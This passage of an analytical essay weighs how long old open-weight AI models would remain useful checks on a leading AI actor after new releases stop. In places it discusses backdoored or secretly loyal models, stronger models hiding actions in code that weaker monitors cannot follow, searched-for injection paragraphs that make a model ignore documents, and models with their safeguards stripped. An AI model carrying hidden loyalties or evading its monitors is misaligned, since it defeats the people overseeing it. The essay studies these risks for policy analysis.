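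But the result depends heavily on the starting point. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Fable 5.2, the frontier rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year, which is only moderately faster than the earlier trend of about 15. Epoch AI also changed how it calculates ECI scores in the meantime, which moved the scores of strong models by about a point on average. Some of the apparent acceleration may also come from the timing of releases, since a company can hold back a model for months before releasing it. Epoch AI says Fable 5.2 is above the trend that held before GPT-6 Astra, and that AI's contributions to research could speed up progress, but it treats the score as just one data point.

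AI developers sometimes publish the share of their code or research that AI produces. A large share doesn't necessarily mean a large increase in speed, because the rest of the work still takes time. Suppose AI does a share a of the work k times as fast, and the remaining work takes as long as before. The whole project is then faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − a + a ÷ k)

If AI does a quarter of a project's work ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.3 times as fast. Even if AI did that quarter instantly, the project would go only 1.33 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to speed up at least half of the work, and to double it again the next year, at least three-quarters. The slow remainder probably includes waiting for chips to finish experiments, which a faster programmer can't shorten much.

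However, the formula assumes that AI only does the same research faster. AI might also find better ideas or choose more useful experiments, in which case s could rise more than the share of automated work suggests.

Growth in computing power doesn't suggest that the pace will double every year either. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. That may still be enough to keep progress steady, but for the pace to double every year, most of the extra speed will have to come from better methods.

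The longer record also shows much milder acceleration. In the Lyptus Research study, time horizons for hacking doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. A pace that doubled every year from 2019 to 2026 would have become 128 times as fast. But AI did very little AI research for most of that time, so the record can't rule out future compounding.

Pauses in frontier training would slow the growth of the gap. If all the leading developers made no progress for two months of the first year, s would average 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83. The gap after a year would then be 14 months instead of 16, and the ratio of time horizons would be 11 instead of 16. A two-week pause would reduce the gap by only half a month. If just one company paused, its competitors might keep advancing the frontier. A company might also keep designing its next model during a pause and make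 up some of the lost time afterwards.

A steady pace is therefore the most reasonable assumption for the first year after a halt, but s = 2 is a serious possibility. Over three years or more, compounding is a larger source of uncertainty than everything else in the formula.

### What a gap in months leaves out

Benchmarks become less informative as models approach the maximum score. If an old model solves 95% of the tasks in a test, no new model can beat it by more than 5 points, so the old one may seem to keep up long after it has fallen behind. Testers deal with this by writing harder tests, but they have to run the old models on those too, and they may stop once few customers use those models. People who rely on the frozen stock would need somebody to keep testing it to know how far behind it was.

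Very long time horizons are also hard to measure. In the example where the pace doubles every year, frontier models that could do two-day tasks at the time of the halt would, two years later, be able to do tasks that take a skilled person about 65 working years. Nobody could test that by comparing it with a skilled person's work, so the figure shows little more than that the gap would be enormous.

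Even when two models' time horizons are easy to measure, the ratio between them doesn't measure relative power. Suppose an old model has a time horizon of 8 hours and the frontier model has one of 128 hours. Both will usually succeed at a two-hour job, so the difference there may be small. The old model may almost never succeed at a 100-hour job that can't easily be split up, which leaves its owner worse off than the ratio of 16 suggests. The old model becomes useful again if a person can divide that job into short pieces and check each one. The leading actor's power would also depend on how many copies of its model it could run, what data and money it had, and whether other people cooperated with it.

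## Which checks survive a growing gap, and which do not?

How much a growing gap matters depends on what people want an old model for. Some checks need only a *fixed level* of ability. If a hospital's supplier cuts it off, the hospital can keep summarising patient records with any model that does it well enough, even if better models exist elsewhere. Other checks need *near-parity*, meaning the old model has to be almost as good as the model it is up against. For example, a bank needs near-parity when it uses AI to defend itself against a hacker's AI.

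The two groups overlap, because the ability a job requires can rise as other people get better AI.

### Keeping a service going after a cut-off

An organisation with the weights and the hardware to run them can keep working when a supplier stops serving it. The best evidence is the American order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw its strongest models. According to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, OpenAI agreed shortly afterwards to let the government approve every customer for its newest model, GPT-5.6. The government could therefore also block users who tried to switch from Anthropic's models to GPT-5.6.

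Companies also cut customers off for their own reasons. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, after SpaceX bought Cursor. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that OpenAI said Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI served 5% of its customers. Cursor already had Composer 2.5, built on old Kimi weights, but Anthropic also promised to keep supplying Cursor. Old weights matter more when every closed supplier refuses at once, or when one government can give orders to all of them.

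Even a small drop in quality can create much more work for staff. Suppose a public office receives 1,000 letters a day and its closed model answers 95% of them correctly without help, leaving 50 for the staff. If an old model can answer only 80%, the staff have to deal with 200, four times as many. This check fails when the old model leaves more work than the staff can handle.

### Private use

A closed provider can record what its customers ask, and Casper and colleagues list misuse monitoring and identity checks among the normal safeguards for closed models. These safeguards would also let a leading actor see that a newspaper was investigating it. If the newspaper runs an old model on its own machines, the developer can't see what it asks. Tse and colleagues count this as a risk because developers can't detect abuse, but they also list privacy among the benefits of open weights.

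Private use may be the most durable check because the model's age hardly matters. It fails when information leaks outside the model. Searching the web reveals the model's queries, and somebody else controls a rented server. The leading actor could also use a stronger hacking model to break into the newspaper's computers. Private use therefore depends on the newspaper's defences, which must come closer to matching the leading actor's capabilities.

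### A limit on prices

A closed provider can't charge much for a job that customers can do cheaply with an old model. Suppose the old model's work is worth u₀ to a customer and costs c to produce, while the closed model's work is worth u₁. The customer will pay the closed provider a price p only if

p ≤ c + (u₁ − u₀)

For example, suppose the old model does a job worth $10 to a customer at a cost of $2. The customer is $8 better off. If a closed model does the job well enough to be worth $13, its provider can charge up to $5, and if a later closed model makes it worth $30, the provider can charge up to $22. At either price, the customer is still $8 better off. Old weights therefore protect what the customer could already gain on the day of the halt, but without other competition, the leading provider can keep the value of all later progress. If the old model can't do a job at all, it doesn't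 limit what the provider can charge for it.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies which found that open models cost 70–90% less to use than closed models of equal ability. One of the studies also found that market shares in an online marketplace moved with relative price and ability. On OpenRouter, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026, according to Dawn. In *Edition 15*, the analyst Nick Patience (2026) argues that open models can limit what closed providers charge even without winning market share, because customers only need to be able to switch.

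Björkegren studied American government bonds around 47 AI releases. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points in the 15 trading days before and after a typical closed release, and rose by about the same amount around open releases. Investors may expect the two kinds of model to have different economic effects, but Björkegren warns that the sample is small and other explanations are possible.

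All this evidence comes from a period when developers kept releasing new open models. After a halt, the price limit would last longest for routine work such as translation, sorting and simple programming, and would tighten as old models became cheaper to run. It would do little for customers who needed the newest abilities.

### Research and auditing

Researchers with a model's weights can measure what happens inside it, change parts of it and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. A closed provider can change or withdraw a model while researchers are still studying it. In April 2025 OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The rollback was good for users, but outsiders could no longer study the faulty version.

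Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 as a near-frontier model whose open weights made independent safety research possible. After a halt, R1 would still be available, but it would become less and less like the models governments and companies were using. A finding about how R1 reasons might not apply to a much stronger model trained differently.

Old weights also don't let anyone inspect the leading actor's own model. If the leading actor allowed it, an auditor could use an old model to write thousands of test questions for the closed one and compare the answers. This would catch crude faults, such as treating one political party worse than another, but not faults that only an equally capable examiner could recognise, such as a subtle error in a long technical design.

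Even old open models are hard to audit fully. In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital points out that access to a model's weights isn't enough to prove that it has no backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. It cites research in which deliberately planted behaviour survived several kinds of further training. Sequoia invests in AI companies and is arguing for stronger American open models, but the technical point doesn't depend on that.

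### When the required standard rises

A firm can be as productive as it was on the day of the halt and still go out of business. Suppose an employee with an old model writes two reports a day. The employee costs $300 a day and the model $20, so each report costs $160. A rival's employee earns the same but writes six reports a day with a frontier model that costs $60 a day, so each report costs $60.

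If competition pushes the price down to $60, the first firm earns $120 a day per employee and spends $320. To break even, it would have to cut the employee's pay to $100. The old model writes reports as well as before, but what it costs the firm to stay in business now depends on its rival's productivity. Sequoia similarly says that if China stopped releasing its strongest models, existing products would not break but would fall behind.

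Other standards can rise in similar ways. An insurer may stop covering a clinic that uses an outdated model, or customers may come to expect an answer in minutes. But cassava disease doesn't become harder to recognise when a company trains a better model.

The previous section's formula can be adapted to show how long an old model remains good enough. Suppose that at the time of the halt it exceeds the required level by m months of frontier progress. After that, a share λ of the frontier's progress is added to the requirement. With φ as the carry-over share and s as the speed of the frontier, the model falls below the requirement after

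t = m ÷ ((λ − φ) × s) months

If λ is no larger than φ, the model never falls below it. The table assumes a margin of six months (m = 6) and a steady frontier (s = 1).

| Share of progress that raises the requirement (λ) | Old model doesn't improve (φ = 0) | A quarter of progress carries over (φ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never fails | Never fails |
| 0.25 | 2 years | Never fails |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 2 years |
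| 1 | 6 months | 8 months |

A pure fixed-level check has λ = 0, and a pure contest with the frontier has λ = 1. Most commercial uses are probably in between. The "never" entries in the last column are optimistic, because people are unlikely to keep finding improvements to old weights at a constant rate for many years.

### Defence against stronger models

Attackers and defenders often look for the same flaws in software. A defender who finds a flaw first can repair it, but an attacker with a better model may find flaws that the defender's model missed. In the British and American tests of browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the leading American models often did. Finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it, so K3 might still have helped to repair some of them. But a defender who relied on K3 to judge which flaws were dangerous would have badly underestimated the danger.

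Defenders have some advantages that don't depend on AI. They know their own systems, and they can keep backups offline, remove software they don't need and disconnect important machines from the internet. These advantages can make up for part of the gap, but a newspaper or a bank can't disconnect everything.

Old models may be enough to defend against ordinary criminals for much longer. If the leading actor keeps its best hacking models to itself, most criminals will have to use the same old open models as everyone else. Banks may be ahead of them, because companies sometimes give defenders special access to newer models. Anthropic, for instance, has offered its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations for defensive work. That access does not protect them if the attacker is Anthropic itself or a government that can give it orders.

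Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 blog essay, argues that a gap makes open models less dangerous. If closed frontier models are six months ahead, people can use them to learn of new dangers and prepare before open models catch up. A halt to new open releases would lengthen that lead, making society safer from people who misuse open models but leaving everyone who relied on those models less safe from the leading actor.

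### Military and economic competition

An army with better AI may plan faster, recognise targets sooner or break into the other side's networks. The military value of old weights therefore depends on what AI the opponent has. Governments seem to share this view. China's draft export controls would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Charles Li, an analyst at the security organisation TeamT5, told Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly treats its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets.

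No public evidence shows how large a gap in AI ability would decide a war. Some military tasks, such as translating intercepted messages or planning maintenance, need only a fixed level of ability. A country with nuclear weapons can also deter a stronger opponent if it can still retaliate after an attack. However, that protection comes from the weapons, not from old AI models, and it would fail if a much better AI helped the opponent find and destroy those weapons first.

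Economic competition between countries works like competition between the two firms, except that a country can protect its companies with tariffs or rules that favour local suppliers, so they don't have to match foreign productivity immediately. Its people would then pay more for the same goods. This protection would become more expensive as the gap grew, and it wouldn't help exporters in foreign markets.

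### AI research

Old models can write code, prepare training data and run experiments for people who want to build new ones. But the leading actor can use better models for the same work. Suppose two laboratories have equal staff and chips, but AI makes the one with better models three times as fast and the one with old models 1.2 times as fast. After two years, the first has done research that would have taken six years without AI, and the second has done 2.4 years' worth.

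Many developers outside the frontier companies seem to depend on new open releases for their research. According to Sequoia, the American company Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model from scratch but used data written by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in later training. The terms for GPT and Claude prohibit using their answers this way. Astral Codex Ten points out that people can use an open model but can't improve on it as a frontier laboratory could, and finds this limit reassuring because otherwise every user could become a frontier developer.

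This check may fail sooner than the others because AI research widens the gap. It would last longer if chip shortages slowed the leading actor, or if research depended mainly on human ideas.

### Would old models obstruct a coup?

The worst outcome that people hope open weights will help prevent is a small group using AI to take control of a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can refuse to carry out orders, and workers can strike. The paper describes several ways advanced AI could remove the need for that cooperation.

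A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. An old model on a university's server would do almost nothing to stop this, because the check on such a leader was that staff could refuse orders. Trade unions and opposition parties could use old models to organise and to get legal advice in private, but they would lose most of their power if the government no longer needed people's work.

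Old open-weight models could also help people plotting to seize power. A general who wants an AI staff could fine-tune an open model to obey him, without going through a closed provider that could refuse to serve him or at least notice what he was doing. Old models might not be good enough to run an army, but they could replace some of the staff of a ministry or a police headquarters.

Somebody inside an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them. That loyalty could spread if the government used the model widely or if the model helped to build its successors. Old open models are more helpful here, because weights published before the plot began can't contain a loyalty that the plotters added to a later model. A ministry could keep several old models from different countries for sensitive work, or use them to look for suspicious instructions in software that the new model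 wrote.

Old models could have backdoors of their own, although different developers are unlikely to have planted the same one. A more serious problem is that a much stronger model might hide what it is doing in code that an old model can't understand. The ability needed to check simple software stays the same as models improve, but checking a frontier model's most complicated work takes a model that is nearly as capable.

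A few people might have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about how companies use models internally, describes a hypothetical case in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next model and eventually start using it to gain power for themselves.

Old models help least against this route, because the plotters' advantage is having abilities that nobody else has, and that advantage increases as the gap grows. An employee who noticed the plot could use an old model to organise the evidence without the company seeing it, and journalists could use one to examine that evidence. But somebody would still have to notice the plot in time. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing powerful capabilities with several independent parties, but already-released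 models provide only the capabilities of earlier years.

Power can also shift slowly. An elected leader might use AI over several years to spy on opponents, influence elections and weaken the courts. Old models would probably help most in this case, because courts, newspapers and opposition parties would still be working and would need tools that the leader couldn't watch or switch off. The models would help less as the leader replaced more people or got better at breaking into these institutions' computers.

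### The argument over permanent access

Defenders of open weights say that a permanent minimum of access prevents total dependence. Astral Codex Ten calls open weights the only way for users to truly own an AI and describes the choice as "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) argues that an institution that controls access to the frontier can begin to see itself as the frontier's governor. Konwinski accepts that many people who run the leading companies have good intentions, but says that good intentions are not a system of government.

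NVIDIA's open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, makes the industry's case that open weights strengthen competition and reduce risk. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among its signatories and quotes its argument that closed models can also fail or be misused. Some of these companies have obvious commercial interests, such as NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run open models. But Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google, which sell mostly closed models, also signed. Anthropic did not sign but, according to Astral Codex Ten, separately stated its support for open models without dangerous capabilities.

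Critics reply that models that stay available also stay open to misuse. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, point to thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, from which users have removed the safeguards. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models for malicious uses before release, but hundreds of abliterated versions followed. Casper and colleagues add that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

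Defenders answer that criminals will keep their copies whatever the law says, so a restriction would mainly take the models away from honest users. This argument is especially strong for models already released, since nobody can withdraw them, but it doesn't justify releasing the next one. Özcan and colleagues mostly discuss future releases, and they accept that open weights help start-ups, teachers, governments and independent researchers. They propose stricter conditions for more capable models, including limiting access to verified users in some high-risk fields. Someone would then have to decide who counts as verified, and Konwinski worries about that kind of power.

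A halt would make some kinds of misuse less serious over time. An old model can't do much against a bank that has repaired every flaw the model can find. Other harms need only a fixed level of ability. An old image generator will always be able to make abusive pictures of a real child, and an old language model can still help deceive a lonely person. For biological weapons, the danger depends on whether defences improve. Özcan and colleagues suggest stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to turn a model's advice into a weapon.

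The largest open models also need expensive hardware and skilled staff, so Tse and colleagues expect mostly well-resourced groups to misuse frontier open models. That is somewhat reassuring, but the same barrier keeps small newspapers and charities from using these models as a check. The barrier will fall as chips get cheaper.

Both sides worry that one disaster could lead to a ban. Özcan and colleagues think a single major misuse could endanger openness. Astral Codex Ten also expects governments to panic after the first serious attack, but opposes spending political effort on a ban before then, because the benefits of open models deserve a chance. It argues that hacking or a small biological attack would probably trigger a reaction before anything much worse happened, but admits that AI might improve too quickly for a smaller attack to come first.

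### An opponent with the same weights

The leading actor can download every open model too, and secretly search for inputs that make it fail. With the weights, it can calculate how small changes to an input affect the model's answer, which is much faster than guessing.

An opponent can find a way to fool an old model even by guessing. If one in every 10,000 specially written paragraphs makes the model ignore the rest of a document, a user who tests 100 paragraphs has about a 1% chance of finding one. An opponent who tests 100,000 will almost certainly find one, and can then hide it in files that a newspaper is likely to examine with that model.

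The opponent could use such a paragraph against everyone who runs the same model. Tse and colleagues warn that many products can share a flaw when they depend on a few open models. The developer of a closed model can fix it for all users at once, but each user of an open model has to install the fix, and after a halt there may be no developer left to make one.

Defenders of open weights reply that they can search for flaws too. Tse and colleagues say that testers with open weights can imitate real attacks more closely than testers who can only send questions to a closed model. Users can also fine-tune their copy privately, so that an attack developed on the public version may not work on it. Or they can give the same document to two unrelated models and compare the results. If an attack fooled each model 30% of the time, independently, it would fool both 9% of the time.

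A leading actor that expected this could use its greater computing power and better model to search for an attack that worked on both models. This weakness matters most for people who want to use an old model against the leading actor, and hardly at all for ordinary users who are not targets.

### The last releases may have fewer abilities

The newest models may not be the most useful ones to preserve. In November 2026 Ding and Anderson reported that Chinese developers had begun to reduce their models' offensive cyber abilities before release, as Tencent did with Hy4 and Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai instead carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3.

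The companies had reasons for caution. Ding and Anderson write that the changes followed the Chinese government's proposal to restrict exports. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models were approaching the point where they could do real harm. According to Dawn, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick had predicted in the summer that China would not want models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos to be open either.

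Developers can reduce a dangerous ability by leaving material about it out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that this has worked well for some biological knowledge, although one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. They consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, because the two use much of the same knowledge. Ding and Anderson say the recent Chinese models are better at defence, but they give no test scores, so it is unclear how much either ability changed.

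Moonshot probably could not rely on filtering the training data alone for K3.1 Pro, because the model started with whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking. Some of that knowledge may still be in the weights, and someone with enough computing power might be able to restore it through fine-tuning. Tencent could have filtered Hy4's data from the start, which would make hacking ability harder to restore. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, called removing such material from training a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but "not perfect".

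The reduction makes little difference to most of the fixed-level checks. A hospital doesn't need an offensive hacking model to summarise records, and a model with fewer dangerous abilities makes fewer of them permanently available for misuse. However, a security team may need to imitate an attacker to test its own network, and K3.1 Pro could refuse or do the job badly. Such a team would have reason to keep the original K3 too and test both before choosing which to rely on.
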